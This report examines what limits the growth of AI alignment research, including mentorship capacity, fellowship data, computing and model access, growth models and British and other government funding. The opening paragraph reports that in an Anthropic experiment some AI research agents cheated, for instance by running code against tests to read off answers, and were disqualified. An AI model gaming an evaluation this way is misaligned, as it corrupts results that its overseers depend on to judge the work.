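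The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, scoring 0.94, but less well on coding, scoring 0.47. The method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also cheated. One that was supposed to predict whether code was correct ran the code against tests and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

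The experiments were cheap, but deciding which results to believe still required experienced people. Anthropic suggests that evaluation could become the core bottleneck in alignment research. It also raises the possibility that research taste will matter less, because agents that try enough ideas might find what a researcher with excellent taste would have found. But the company chose a problem with a single numerical score, and admits that most alignment problems are less tidy.

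Others expect human judgement to remain the limit for a while. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in the early stages of automation, people would still have to judge whether findings apply outside the experiment and whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) wrote that the main bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing among them, and thought this unlikely to change within 18 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper, attributes the bottleneck to a lack of institutional capacity instead.

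These are arguments and one favourable experiment, so they don't establish how much senior time AI will save or use up. But they do suggest that a government would take a risk by hiring many people whose main skill was running experiments.

### Managers and operations staff

Some people think the scarcest staff are generalists, meaning programme managers, operations staff, founders and others who keep organisations running. In spring 2026, people launching a three-month residency for generalists claimed that research vacancies attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attracted hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants. They counted about 20 research fellowships but only about seven programmes for other roles. They expected those seven to produce about 300 fellows that year, a small fraction of the research total.

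They had spoken to around 30 senior people at safety organisations, but they were also recruiting for their own programme. They counted only applicants who were strongly committed to AI safety and knew the field well as qualified, which rules out nearly every experienced manager outside the field.

A separate set of eight interviews, mostly at governance and training organisations, gave a more mixed picture. One leader of a small research organisation had filled the last difficult vacancy through a personal referral and did not count operations among the main problems. Another interviewee described a senior professional who arrived with no experience of AI safety, learned enough within weeks and made a large difference. Interviewees disagreed about research managers, with one saying that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to the research and another that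 seniority mattered more.

Hobbhahn worried about operations before he started Apollo Research, but he found that good people were available if the job was attractive. The 2024 MATS study likewise found that organisations often hired managers successfully from outside the field. Its interviewees at growing non-profits began to need managers badly at around 20 staff, when the founders could no longer organise everything themselves.

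The shortage is probably real at growing organisations, and employers make it worse by asking for knowledge of the field in roles that need little of it. An experienced finance director or head of operations can learn the basics of alignment research much faster than a new researcher can learn to run a research programme. Governments also have plenty of experience hiring administrators.

### Computing power

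The evidence on access to computing covers AI researchers in universities generally, and none of it separates out those working on alignment. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions, recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. A typical respondent had access to four GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, for days at a time. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing.

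Academics have very little computing power compared with companies, but this may not be what limits most academics' output. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which most academic researchers did not feel that computing power was their main constraint. It also cites three other studies that found unequal access was keeping researchers out of frontier work.

Studies of citations disagree as well. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers using more computing tended to receive more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined leading conference papers on language processing and reached the more sceptical conclusion in its title. Even a correlation would be weak evidence that computing leads to citations, because a famous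 laboratory can attract both.

Much useful alignment work needs only small models. The stronger model in Anthropic's experiment had about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Anthropic says all its fellows' projects use open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. Computing power is more likely to limit research on how a change in the early training of a large model affects its behaviour, since researchers may have to repeat the training several times.

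Governments can relieve this shortage fairly easily. In its first two and a half years, an American pilot scheme for shared AI resources supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states.

### Access to frontier models

Money helps less with getting access to the newest commercial models. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets her examine the numbers inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and that deeper access is highly limited. Even black-box access can be frustrating, because developers cap the number of requests and sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results.

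*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access, partly because companies and evaluators describe current arrangements inconsistently. Both papers concern people who test models for danger, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment researchers. But a researcher looking for signs of deception inside a model needs deeper access than someone checking its answers.

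Open-weights models can replace commercial ones for many questions, but not all. In Anthropic's experiment, agents found a method that worked very well on small open models but did not produce a clear benefit when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. An outside group could have found the method but could not have run that later test. Access to commercial models is therefore probably a bottleneck for checking whether findings apply to the most capable systems, though not for getting started in the field.

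### What a public budget would change

The evidence supports different bottlenecks for different employers, with the least certainty about universities.

| Employer | Likeliest bottleneck | Probable effect of much more public money |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Experienced researchers and engineers | Little direct effect, since the companies pay their own staff |
| Non-profits with fewer than 10 staff | Money, or a funder's time to assess them | More research fairly soon, until the founders have no time left to supervise |
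| Non-profits with 10 to 30 staff | Managers and senior researchers | More managers from other fields, and less improvement in supervision |
| Universities | Supervisors who know alignment, and computing for large experiments | More computing quickly, and more posts than supervisors can support |
| State institutes | Senior researchers, who are hard to keep | More posts, and higher salaries where pay rules allow |

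At Hobbhahn's figure of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, a thousand more researchers would cost $100 million to $300 million a year. If the estimate of about 1,000 FTEs is right, that would roughly double the field for less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. Salaries have probably risen since 2023, and Coefficient Giving has many other things to fund, but the sum is still small enough to suggest that a lack of money isn't the only thing limiting the field's size.

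If each grantmaker could direct $30 million a year, three to ten of them could distribute the whole amount. They would need more time if they gave it to hundreds of individuals instead of a few large organisations. A government could probably find the grantmakers, administrators and computing within a year or so.

The government would have much more trouble finding people to supervise a thousand newcomers than funding their posts. Most people who could supervise them well already work in alignment, and if the government hired them, their current teams would lose their supervisors. A large public budget would therefore ease the shortage of money and posts but worsen the shortage of senior researchers, at least for the first few years.

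## How many newcomers senior researchers can train

Mentorship capacity is the number of newcomers that senior researchers can supervise effectively. Nobody appears to have measured it for alignment research. Figures from fellowships and simple arithmetic suggest that the field could take on a hundred or more newcomers fairly quickly, but that 2,000 arriving at once would exceed its capacity for years.

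A research project, unlike a course exercise, has no known answer, and a beginner often can't tell a bad idea from a bug. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, written by a MATS fellow from early 2026, describes how the fellows in one group presented their week's experiments to two mentors every Thursday. The fellow often learned at these meetings that a full day's work could never have succeeded.

The same fellow avoided two other dead ends through conversations over dinner, because other fellows knew who was already working on the ideas. A government could provide that sort of help by putting newcomers in a building with established groups. It would be harder to add more of the Thursday meetings, since each takes nearly an hour of two experienced people's time.

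### Applicants, places and hours

According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. MATS used language models to screen and score them, which left 804 for the mentors to consider. Mentors invited 519 of these to a work test or interview and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 people, 5.7% of applicants. The Anthropic Fellows programme took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in one round.

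Choosing newcomers takes up senior researchers' time before any training starts. MATS mentors tested or interviewed about four people for each offer, and the results are noisy. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped applicants get in but were unrelated to mentors' ratings. A government therefore couldn't avoid much of the training by selecting only people who need little of it.

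MATS promises an hour a week with a mentor, but this is only a rough guide to the time mentors spend. One of the programme's research managers writes in *What I like about MATS and research management* that the default meeting is 30 minutes. The median fellow surveyed for the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reported two hours of communication a week, which probably includes messages.

At two hours a week each, three fellows would take up 15% of a mentor's 40-hour week, and ten would take up half of it. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that Neel Nanda took ten fellows that winter, after trying out 30 people in a month-long training phase. It also reports that 95% of the mentors surveyed said one more fellow would slow their own projects.

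Some company managers have even larger groups. In an early 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 direct reports. But those employees had already passed a very demanding hiring process. Kidd thought companies with such large groups were choosy because each new person had to justify the extra management.

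MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors. The figures below for the three later cohorts come from its *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* and from a symposium report (MATS, 2026).

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | About 3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | Over 50 | At most 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

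The number of mentors rose more than fourfold in two and a half years, while the number of fellows roughly doubled. Some of the fall in the ratio of fellows to mentors may come from groups in which several mentors share fellows. The rise in mentors shows that a programme can find many more supervisors if it looks for them, but it doesn't show that anyone can train senior researchers at that speed, because most of the new mentors had presumably been working in the field already.

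More people have offered to mentor for MATS than it could use. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 researchers applied to mentor for winter 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have about 80 places. A year earlier, Rocket and colleagues described mentor time as the limiting factor, but also reported that a lack of money had forced MATS to give its chosen mentors fewer fellows than they wanted.

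More funding would therefore have bought more training in those years. If half of the unmet requests for winter 2024–25 came from good mentors, about 70 more people could have had a place. But MATS doesn't consider everyone who volunteers to mentor suitable. It advertised for a *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* to seek out more mentors, which would be odd if it wanted the surplus volunteers it already had.

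Other programmes accept less experienced mentors. SPAR, whose projects typically last three months, lets junior graduate students and MATS fellows lead projects close to their own research. This increases the number of places, but a mentor who started a year ago may be little better than a newcomer at judging which projects are worth doing.

### What fellows do afterwards

In late 2026 MATS reported that 75% of people who had finished the program before that year were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. That is slightly lower than the 80% it had reported for earlier groups, perhaps because recent fellows had had less time to find jobs. Working in the field doesn't necessarily mean having a permanent job. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reported that 49% of respondents to a 2024 survey had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% did independent research.

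Neither figure has a control group, but Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done without MATS. Of these fellows, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said alignment research with one. These were guesses by people who had just won a place, but they suggest that a large minority would have entered the field anyway.

A better test would follow the 63 people whom mentors ranked in 2026 but who ended up on the waiting list. They resemble the people who got offers much more closely than the average applicant does, so a large difference between the two groups' careers a few years later would be good evidence that the fellowship caused it.

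It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training. MATS surveyed former fellows in 2025 and asked what had helped them. They mentioned improved skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Those who replied were probably more successful than average. If a reference is valuable because a respected researcher knows the fellow's work well, a mentor with 20 fellows can't give each of them as useful a reference as a mentor with only a few.

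### A simple growth model

Suppose a field has S senior researchers, each supervising k juniors. Training takes T years, so each year about kS/T juniors finish. A share p of them become senior researchers, and a share a of existing senior researchers leave. The number of senior researchers then grows at a yearly rate of

kp/T − a.

Suppose 120 senior researchers each supervise three juniors. Training takes four years, 40% of juniors become senior, and 8% of senior researchers leave each year. The number of senior researchers then grows at a rate of 3 × 0.4 / 4 − 0.08 = 0.22, which compounds to about 25% a year. These inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, and the result's resemblance to the field's recent growth is not evidence that they are right.

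If a government paid for 2,000 newcomers at once, each senior researcher would have about 17 of them, even after dropping all existing juniors. To keep three per supervisor, the field would need 667 senior researchers, which would take nearly eight years growing at 0.22 a year. If training took two years instead of four, the wait would fall to 3.3 years.

| Change to the example | Yearly growth in senior researchers | Years until they can supervise 2,000 newcomers |
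|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 7.8 |
| Training takes 2 years | 68% | 3.3 |
| Training takes 6 years | 13% | 14.3 |
| Each senior researcher supervises 6 | 68% | 2.0 |
| Only 20% of juniors become senior | 7% | 24.5 |
| 16% of senior researchers leave each year | 15% | 12.2 |
| The field starts with 240 senior researchers | 25% | 4.6 |

The share of newcomers who become senior matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is poor. After the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors told Rocket and colleagues that 77% of the fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 16% could found a new safety research organisation. A senior researcher needs a level of ability somewhere between those two. The mentors also gave these ratings after ten weeks rather than four years, so 40% could be too high or too low.

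Group size has the largest effect in the table, because larger groups produce more senior researchers and reduce the number needed. But the example assumes that juniors learn as well in a group of six as in a group of three. If each senior researcher took 17 juniors, the field would produce about as many new senior researchers per year as before even if only 7% of the juniors reached that level, instead of 40%.

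The model therefore isn't proof that large groups are a mistake, since that depends on how much worse the training gets as groups grow, which nobody appears to have measured in alignment. The model also leaves out the research that supervisors give up and the years that unsuccessful juniors spend in the field. If only 7% of the 2,000 became senior, about 1,860 wouldn't, though many of them might still do useful work in a team.

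The formula is too optimistic about timing because it assumes that a quarter of the juniors finish every year, starting with the first. People who start a four-year training together finish together, four years later. If everyone takes exactly four years and supervisors fill places as soon as they open, long-run growth is about 15% a year and the wait is about 12 years.

On the other hand, the example's figure of 120 supervisors is probably too low. MATS alone had 100 mentors in summer 2026, although not all of them would count as senior. The year's AI safety fellowships amount to perhaps 500 to 600 FTEs, but the example's supervisors could take only 360, so either the field has more supervisors than the example assumes or many fellows get less supervision than it assumes. An influx of 2,000 full-time newcomers would still need three to four times as much supervised time as all these fellowships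 combined.

### A model of philanthropic money

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a similar influx from private donors. It assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders become able to turn their shares into cash in 2028. In the model, funding available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, about 31 times the 2025 level of $0.22 billion, and then stays flat. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it well in 2028, or 4.2 times the 2025 level. About $20 billion goes unused by the end of 2032, and the field cannot absorb a full year's funding until 2033.

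Chuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast. The amount of money depends on share prices, when the owners sell, and how much they give to AI safety rather than other causes. All of it comes from two sources, so one delayed stock-market listing would change the result a lot. A larger baseline than the 2025 figure would also make the jump look smaller. Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026 are more than four times that figure, although they cover more than the narrow category in the model.

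Unlike the assumptions about share prices, the limit on absorption also applies to public money, because supervisors have the same number of hours whoever pays the newcomers. Chuzeville only outlines how the model sets that limit, so the figure of 4.2 is weak evidence. It is also fairly optimistic, because the model's capacity, adjusted for the supply of talent, grows from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035, or about 49% a year. At the 25% growth in the earlier example, the field couldn't absorb $6.84 billion a year until about 2037.

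Spending can grow faster than the number of supervisors if each researcher gets a higher salary or more computing. MATS, for instance, has raised its computing budget from $12,000 to $24,000 per fellow without needing more mentors. A government could spend quite a lot this way. But a public agency often has to spend its budget within a year or two or lose it, while a foundation can leave money invested until the field is ready. So the agency would be under more pressure to fund people whom nobody had time to train.

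### Does the quality of supervisors matter?

Good evidence on this comes from German mathematics. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish professors and political opponents from the universities. Some mathematics departments, including Göttingen's, lost leading researchers, while others lost nobody. In a 2010 study, the economist Fabian Waldinger compared how doctoral students fared in both groups of departments before and after the dismissals. Strong students usually choose strong departments and might have done well anywhere, but the dismissals changed the quality of the professors for reasons unrelated to the students.

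Waldinger measured quality by how often other mathematicians cited the professors' work. One standard deviation in quality is roughly the gap between an average department and one better than five-sixths of the others. An increase of that size raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by about 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by about 10 points.

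These effects are large for a field trying to produce its own supervisors. If weaker supervision reduced the share of juniors who become senior from 40% to 30%, growth in the earlier example would fall from 25% to about 16% a year. The comparison is loose, because mathematics students in the 1930s had no online courses or AI systems to help them, a department that loses its best professors suffers in other ways, and much alignment work is closer to engineering than to pure mathematics. But a government that promoted people early to get enough supervisors would risk losing some of the benefit of strong supervision.

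### Paying for results instead of training

Boyd Kane, who was about to start a MATS fellowship, proposed avoiding the need for mentors with a public website of research bounties. Established researchers would post open questions, organisations would attach money to the ones they cared about, and anyone could try to answer them. He compared this with the rewards that software companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Newcomers could judge from the size of a bounty whether a question was worth months of work, and a successful answer would help them get hired. Kane hoped that money, rather than people's time, would then limit the field.

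One mentor replied that judging the answers takes so long that bounties would do little to ease the shortage of mentors. The mentor added that an hour spent mentoring at MATS would probably lead to more research than an hour spent writing and judging bounties. Good questions are also hard to write, because they have to be precise and still capture something important. Kane acknowledged that he didn't know how to limit the burden on researchers.

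Rough arithmetic supports the mentor. A MATS fellow who gets two hours a week for 12 weeks uses 24 hours of a mentor's time. If ten people submit work for a bounty and each submission takes three hours to check properly, judging takes 30 hours, and nine of the ten may get neither money nor useful comments. Kane suggested that language models could filter out careless submissions. That would help, but the submissions that take longest to check are those that look good and might be wrong.

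He also considered letting a prediction market decide. An organisation would bet that no paper on the question would reach a certain number of citations, and researchers with a good paper would bet against it shortly before publishing. This removes the need for a judge, but it pays researchers for being cited, which favours those with well-known colleagues. Researchers might also have to wait a year or more for the money.

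Another reader pointed out that bounties pay only after the work is done. The reader would consider a grant of £40,000 a year with a possible £20,000 bonus, but couldn't afford nine months of unpaid work for a probable £60,000. A government could combine bounties with living grants, but it would then have to decide who deserved a grant, which is much of what fellowship programmes already do.

Bounties would work best for questions with a clear numerical test, such as whether a new method detects more hidden misbehaviour than an old one without raising more false alarms. Entries would be easy to judge, and a newcomer with no connections could win. But Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers suggested that AI agents are also most useful on such problems. Bounties seem worth trying for finding people, but much less promising for training them.

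### Research managers

MATS tried a more modest way to save mentors' time. It used to offer fellows optional meetings about planning and productivity. In autumn 2023, a staff member began meeting weekly with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez and sending Perez a written report on their progress and problems. MATS adopted the arrangement more widely that winter and called it research management.

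A research manager typically meets each fellow for about half an hour a week. *About my job research manager* lists the manager's tasks as reviewing progress, planning and criticising experiments, setting goals, and working out what to ask the mentor. Managers also help fellows with disputes, career plans and sleep, so that mentors can use their short meetings for research. The fellow from early 2026 found the managers surprisingly helpful, and thought they were more like life coaches who specialised in research than ordinary managers.

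Mentors reported small savings. The median mentor told Rocket and colleagues that the arrangement had made them about 10% more productive, had saved them four hours over the programme and was worth $3,000 to them. A mentor who spends two hours a week with each of three fellows spends about 60 hours with them over ten weeks, so four hours is about 7% of that time. The median fellow also reported getting 10% more done. These figures are self-reported, and Rocket and colleagues were reporting on their own programme.

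If a 10% gain let each senior researcher in the example supervise 3.3 juniors instead of three, the wait for enough supervisors would fall from nearly eight years to about six and a half. That assumption is generous, but the improvement is worth having. A government can also hire research managers more easily than senior researchers. A manager with good research training might save more time by catching obvious mistakes before the mentor sees them, but the mentor would still have to decide whether the project is worth continuing.

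## What governments have paid for so far

Governments had paid for some alignment research by late 2026, but not nearly enough to cause an influx. The best-documented programme, Britain's Alignment Project, probably pays for about 90 full-time researchers for two years, and many of them would otherwise be doing other academic work. Governments have given larger sums to institutes that test AI models and advise ministers, but published budgets seldom show how much of that money supports alignment.

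### New researchers and existing ones

A government can employ researchers, give grants to people who work elsewhere, or sign contracts for specific work, but none of these guarantees a larger field. If an economics professor who has never worked on alignment wins a grant and hires a doctoral student to study how people could supervise AI systems, the grant has probably created one new alignment researcher and part of another. A grant to a laboratory that has studied deceptive models for years might only replace money from a charity, in which case the field would grow only if the charity then funded someone else. If the grant went to a computer scientist who has spent a decade proving that programs are correct and who added a paragraph about AI to the proposal, a headcount of alignment researchers would rise even though the research had hardly changed.

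Senior government jobs seem to attract mostly people who already work in AI. The AI Security Institute advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. A company that loses a researcher to the government can hire a replacement from a smaller employer, which then hires someone else. The chain may end with a newcomer entering the field, but because experienced people are so scarce, it may also end with an unfilled job.

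Many of the institute's staff also work on other problems. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crime and security. People who join that team are state-funded AI researchers, but they don't work on alignment.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's main effort to support alignment research elsewhere began on 30 July 2025. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a fund of over £15 million, with backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The department's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by 20 February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million and 60 projects in eight countries had won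 grants.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcements don't fully break down the rest, so they don't show how much came from British taxpayers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore favour research that suited it, but a project that one funder disliked could still appeal to another.

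The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and gave each team a research sponsor, an expert who was to spend four weeks helping improve the proposal. Reviewers then chose 60, or about 7.5% of the applications. The institute had originally promised decisions by 19 November 2025. It announced the projects publicly three months after that date, though it may have told the winners sooner.

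Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and can cover salaries, running costs and cloud computing. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones, and the guidance allows payment in advance only in exceptional cases. A new non-profit with three staff might struggle to cover salaries while it waits for the money, though a university can do so easily.

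Grantees can also consult an expert from the institute's alignment team throughout their projects. An hour a week for each of 60 projects would occupy about one and a half full-time researchers, not counting time spent on reports or on choosing the next grantees. The advice is probably worth the time, because many of the grantees are experts in other fields.

One project the institute publicised involves Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how to design rules and share information so that self-interested people produce a good result. An auctioneer, for example, can choose rules under which bidders gain nothing by lying about what an item is worth to them. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to design similar rules for AI systems. They will also study what a system should remember, since developers can make it forget things, which they can't do with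 a person. If a tester questions a model twice about the same task, for instance, the model could be less able to keep a lie consistent without any memory of its first answer.

The other project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Existing optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether it can use this to steer training towards better-aligned models. It will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, so some of the results could help companies build more capable models whether or not they improve alignment.

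All four of these academics were well established before the grant. So were Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who hold Canadian research chairs in AI. They were among four Canadian researchers funded through the project, according to their Alberta institute, Amii (2026). Applicants had to belong to an eligible organisation, and the application form asked for up to five relevant research outputs from them and their collaborators. The scheme was therefore better suited to redirecting professors than to starting careers. Most of the people it brings into research for the first time are probably doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers whom the professors hire, and the announcements don't include how many there are.

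The later work of the 41 shortlisted teams that won no grant could help show how much difference the money made. These teams had passed the same first review as the winners, and most presumably had a sponsor's help with their proposals. If 30 of them found other funding and did the work anyway, the grants probably paid for a lot of research that would have happened without them. If nearly all went back to their old subjects, the project created more alignment research than its critics might expect.

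The department had promised a second round for summer 2026, and in March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* said that applications were still expected to reopen then. By August the institute's website said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Members of the alignment team had left by then, which may have made it harder to judge proposals and advise the winners, but this is a guess.

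An interruption like this matters more to newcomers than to professors. When an alignment grant runs out, an economics professor can go back to economics, but a postdoctoral researcher may have to leave the field just as she is starting to contribute.

### How many researchers £27 million pays for

The institute has not published a headcount, but a rough estimate is possible. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that channels Canada's contribution, listed up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services as part of the support. These credits may be included in the £27 million, which would leave about £22 million for people and other costs. The estimate assumes that the full £22 million is spent on people and that the average project lasts two years.

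Doctoral students are the cheapest researchers. *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* reports that the UK government set aside £2 million at each of two new general AI laboratories for at least ten doctoral students. That is at most £200,000 per student, or £50,000 a year over a four-year doctorate. The other two costs in the table are assumptions that include pensions, office space and overheads.

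| Typical researcher | Cost per year | Full-time researchers for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | £50,000 | 220 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | £120,000 | 92 |
| Experienced researcher at a non-profit | £200,000 | 55 |

The middle row is probably closest, because most projects will employ a mixture of people. If the credits came on top of the £27 million, its figure would be about 112. Equipment, travel and other costs would reduce it.

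Ninety researchers would be 9% of a field of 1,000, but some of them already worked on alignment. If half of them would otherwise have worked on something else, the project increased the field by about 4.5% for two years. Doubling the field at £120,000 per person would cost £120 million a year, about 11 times what the project spends on people under these assumptions.

### ARIA's proofs

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state body that funds risky research, has a larger programme called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million in funding. It grew out of an unusual approach to safety, in which an AI system has to show mathematically that its actions will stay within set limits. If the system controls an electricity grid, for example, researchers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overloaded power line. The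 system must then prove that its way of running the modelled grid will keep within those limits, and a much simpler program checks the proof. This removes the need to trust the AI system, but the proof offers little protection if the model of the grid is inaccurate.

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes how the agency asked theorists to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write such models and proofs. ARIA wanted a single dissertation-length document defining the languages. Whatever the legal form of the agreements, this is closer to a contract than an ordinary academic grant is, because the agency decided in advance what the researchers should produce.

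Most of the theorists lead university groups in mathematics or in program verification, the study of how to prove that software works. A few already worked on AI safety, such as Vanessa Kosoy, whose project applied learning theory to it. Others have projects with titles like "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", which they might well have pursued without any interest in AI. But a title is weak evidence, and ARIA may have gained something useful by getting mathematicians from separate fields to work on the same languages.

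The programme has also moved away from alignment. ARIA now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control. Several theory projects have closed, and the programme's rolling call for proposals is about cybersecurity. Building an AI agent that finds flaws in a hospital's software is alignment research only if the project also studies how to make the agent itself trustworthy. If ARIA spent the whole £59 million on people at £120,000 each per year, it could employ about 120 for four years. The number doing alignment research is probably much lower.

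### The £120 million for the institute

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report that quotes the government's statement, described the funding as part of a package of measures in that month's budget. The institute is to spend the money on testing AI systems, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The itemised list has no separate sum for alignment, and neither report says how long the money has to last.

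The institute's new £120 million equals the estimated cost of doubling the field for a year, but the institute is very unlikely to spend it that way. The government justified the package by citing cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers from AI, and the other large items include £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes. A tenth of the institute's new money would pay for about 100 alignment researchers for one year.

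The institute's smaller grant schemes also have broader aims. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. The research must be work that would not otherwise occur. This condition is sensible but nearly impossible to check, since every applicant has a reason to claim they meet it. Another scheme pays for 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related disruption. Brian Sims reported on a separate Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started with £8.22 million and has GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as one of its partners. It deals with cyber resilience, so its staff belong in a count of AI security researchers.

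### Other governments

The American government spends much less on its institute than the British government does. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at about $10 million for 2026. The British institute has received £360 million (about $480 million) from its government, though presumably over several years. The centre's budget is a poor guide to American spending on alignment research, because the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department also fund research on reliable AI. Much of that research concerns robots, vehicles and other specialised systems, so it is hard to separate the part that counts as alignment.

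In July 2025 the White House called for funding similar to the Alignment Project's, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. No one gets paid from such a call until Congress or an agency provides the money.

Canada offered up to $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, for Canadian researchers in the Alignment Project. Australia's institute joined the project in 2026, but the announcement didn't include the size of its contribution.

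The European Union mainly pays for oversight. Its AI Office employs people to apply the EU's AI law to companies, who appear as non-technical in the organisation list. EU research programmes also fund "trustworthy AI", but that label covers privacy and discrimination as well as alignment, so a university group could move between these topics without changing its funding category.

China, France, India, Japan and Singapore also have institutes. An institute may consist mainly of civil servants who attend international meetings and write guidance, so its existence is weak evidence that a state pays for alignment research. But states also pay for some alignment research without announcing it. Peking University, which has the only Chinese group on the technical list, is public, as are Berkeley and many of the other institutions whose staff publish safety papers. A professor at one of these universities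 who spends half of their state-funded time on alignment is already a half-time government-backed researcher.

### Keeping experienced staff

In TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, argued that philanthropy should pay for AI safety because governments would not move as fast. He also noted that the American and British institutes had struggled to retain staff. He gave no figures, and his organisation funds an alternative to state employment.

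The British institute's technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100. However, an institute's headcount can rise even as it loses senior people, for example if it replaces its chief scientist with five recent graduates.

Geoffrey Irving's departure is the best-known case, and it doesn't fit the usual explanations very well. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called the institute his favourite job to date and wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He now leads Resolution, which started under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Pay or freedom may have mattered more to the colleagues who joined him, so higher salaries might have kept some of them in government, but they probably wouldn't have kept Irving.

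These departures did not shrink the field, since the researchers still work on alignment, but the British government lost senior people it needs to choose grant recipients, advise them and judge what companies claim about their models. Resolution also plans to give a small part of its money to outside researchers, so some former officials will now award private grants instead of government ones.

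Private money has also grown much faster. The Alignment Project looked large when it began with £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer calculated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives Coefficient Giving's spending that year as $168 million, but this includes security, other technical safety work and programmes that bring people into the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion or more in 2026, using the same broader definition.

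Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project and was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project announced its winners nearly seven months after launching. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Coefficient Giving was considering one organisation with a well-known leader, while the institute had to compare 800 applicants and account for public money.

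Because so much private money is available, a government grant to an established non-profit is now more likely than in 2024 to replace a philanthropic grant. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research alone. Public money probably adds more researchers at universities, where it can pay for doctoral students, and in countries that American funders know less well.

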